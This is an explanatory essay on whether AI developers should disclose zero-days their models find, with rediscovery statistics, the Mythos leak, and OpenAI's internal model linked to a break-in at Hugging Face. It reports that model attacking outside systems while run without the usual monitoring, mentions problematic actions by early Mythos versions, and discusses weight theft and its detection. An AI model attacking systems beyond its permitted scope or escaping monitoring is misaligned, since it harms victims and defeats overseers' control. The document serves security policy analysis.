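Keeping a zero-day secret is safest if nobody else finds it. If a criminal or a foreign agency does, the government has left its own citizens open to an attack it could have prevented. Lawfare's article concludes that if rediscovery is rare enough, officials acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report from the research institute RAND, studied a private collection of zero-days and exploits, including some flaws that the public still did not know about. On average, 6.9 years passed between a flaw's private discovery and its public disclosure. Other people found about 5.7% of the flaws in a stockpile within a year. RAND's summary, *Real-world zero-day software vulnerabilities* (2017), concluded that disclosing a flaw may therefore protect the public only modestly. Over 14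 years, the longest period in the data, the share rose to 40%, according to CyberScoop. A steady rate of 5.7% a year would have produced 56%, so the flaws that survived the early years seem to have been harder to find.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found a higher rediscovery rate, 12.7%. The rate ranged from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for the Android phone system, and in both products more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure. Herr told CyberScoop that with rates this high, governments should keep fewer flaws secret or examine each decision more closely.

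The two estimates differ partly because the researchers studied different flaws. RAND got its flaws from people who had kept them private, while Herr and colleagues studied flaws in popular products that many researchers search at once, often for rewards. Chance also matters. *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) describes Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption software that nobody reported for about three years. Then a Google researcher and a Finnish security company found it independently within a few days of each other.

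Both estimates come from a time when people did most of the searching. Experts have different habits and look in different places, while copies of one model largely look in the same places, and models from different companies learn from much of the same code. Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* noted that some flaws go stale much sooner than others. Flaws that a leading model can find are now closer to the kind that goes stale quickly.

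### When a rival reaches the same skill

Secrecy can fail suddenly. Suppose a developer keeps quiet about 1,000 flaws that its model has found. For six months nobody else has a comparable model, and other people find flaws at RAND's rate of 5.7% a year, which comes to about 29 of the 1,000. Then a rival releases a model that can find half of the remaining 971, so anyone who can use it can find about 485 more.

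The rival's release accounted for 94% of the exposed flaws, after six months in which silence seemed to work. A developer that judged its policy by those months would have learned almost nothing about the danger. If repairs take 90 days, the developer needs to report the flaws at least 90 days before the rival's launch. It doesn't know that date, so it has good reason to report them at once.

The same argument applies to news of the model itself. If the developer is years ahead, rivals may learn a great deal from an announcement, and defenders have plenty of time. If rivals are only a few months behind, most already know that the skill is within reach and are working on it, so they learn little from an announcement. Defenders, who mostly do not follow AI research, still get the full benefit of the warning. Secrecy is therefore least useful when rivals are close, as in 2026, when the closest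 were at most a few months behind.

A developer could also report flaws without saying what found them. Software makers would get the information they need to fix the flaws, and rivals would learn less about the model. This can work for a few dozen flaws, but maintainers who receive hundreds of good reports from one company will guess that an AI model found them. Maintainers also need to know that more reports are coming so they can find people to write the fixes.

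### Mythos Preview's 42 days

Anthropic's staff used Mythos for 42 days before the company announced it, but the model stayed secret for only 30 of them. On 26 March 2026, Fortune's *Anthropic says testing Mythos powerful new AI model after data leak* (2026) revealed that the model existed. Anthropic had left a draft blog post in a data store that anyone could search. In the draft, the company named the model and said it believed the model posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks.

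Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing a new model with a small group of early customers. Its spokesperson called the model "a step change" and said the company was being deliberate about how to release it (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic data leak reveals powerful, secret Mythos AI model*). For the next 12 days, thieves and rivals knew roughly what Anthropic had, and most defenders knew no more than that because Anthropic had not yet described what the model could do or whom it would help.

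This leak involved no theft, and the company responsible worried a great deal about security. The case suggests that a developer should have its warning and its help for defenders ready before it starts using the model, in case the news gets out early. A single case doesn't establish how long such secrets usually last.

The 42 days were shorter than the three to nine months that Kokotajlo guessed, though the model must have gained some of its skill during training, before anyone used it widely. Anthropic also used part of the time well, since some of its partners were already searching their software with the model. A developer can evidently withhold a model without hiding what it knows about it. The system card that Anthropic then published was its first for a model it was not making generally available. It runs to more than 240 pages and even describes problematic actions by early internal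 versions.

### OpenAI's internal model

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the July break-in at Hugging Face mainly to a research model, about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI never meant to release. Hugging Face had never heard of the model, so it had no reason to prepare for it.

Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI linked the attack to its own models on 20 July and announced this the next day.

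OpenAI also failed to share important information internally. One team saw early warning signs in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not understand the significance of those signs. The model that the public knew least about also had weaker protection than the models on sale, because OpenAI ran the evaluation without the monitoring it used for most of its staff's coding agents. OpenAI later calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

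Outsiders then had to wait for an explanation. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, and its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's Clément Delangue called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to build defences.

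OpenAI published its full report on 26 August, 36 days after it had accepted responsibility. The AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation the same day. Five weeks is not unreasonable for a complicated inquiry, and early details could have helped other attackers. But OpenAI controlled most of the evidence, and the outside investigators could start only because it gave them access. If the model had stayed inside the company's network, the public might never have learned of it.

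OpenAI (2026) wrote in a 28 July update that it had deactivated the model, encrypted it and closed it to researchers. It expects many other companies' models, including open ones, to reach comparable ability soon, so locking this one away will only delay attackers from getting that ability.

### Why stored weights still need guarding

A stored model cannot cause an accident, because nobody is running it, but a thief could run it without safeguards. Theft is also easy to miss, because copying a file leaves the original in place and a stored model has no users to report odd behavior.

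Encryption scrambles the weights so that nobody can read them without a key. The key then needs as much protection as the weights did. The developer should keep it on a separate system, and can split it among five people so that any three of them, but no fewer, can restore it. The developer must also find every other copy of the weights, because encrypting the final model does not protect a forgotten backup or a snapshot from the week before.

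The size of the weights also helps defenders. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A thief could send that much data out of the building in about 44 hours at 100 megabits per second. If the developer limits outgoing traffic from the storage system to one megabit per second, the same theft would take about 185 days, and somebody would have a fair chance of noticing. The limit would not stop an employee from copying the weights onto a pocket-sized portable drive, which can hold two terabytes.

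The developer can relax these precautions once an open-weight model has the same hacking skill, because a thief then gains little by stealing the developer's model. Until then, a stored model needs about the same protection as one in daily use, and the developer has to keep paying for that protection while getting nothing in return.

### What deletion gives up

Deleting every copy ends the risk of theft, but the developer loses its best tool for finding flaws and the money it spent on training. Investigators who later want to know why the model behaved as it did, or whether an early test understated its ability, can read the old records but cannot run the model again. OpenAI encrypted its research model, which keeps open the possibility of running it again.

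Outsiders cannot easily confirm a deletion. An auditor can watch a developer wipe a set of drives, but nobody can prove that no other copy exists. The training data, the code and the staff's knowledge also remain, so the developer could probably build a similar model in a few months, and its rivals may already be building one.

Deletion makes most sense when a safer model could serve all the same uses, or when the model is a research experiment and the investigation into it has closed. Before deleting a model with rare hacking skill, the developer should use it to look for vulnerabilities in the most widely used software it can, report them, and keep the test results.
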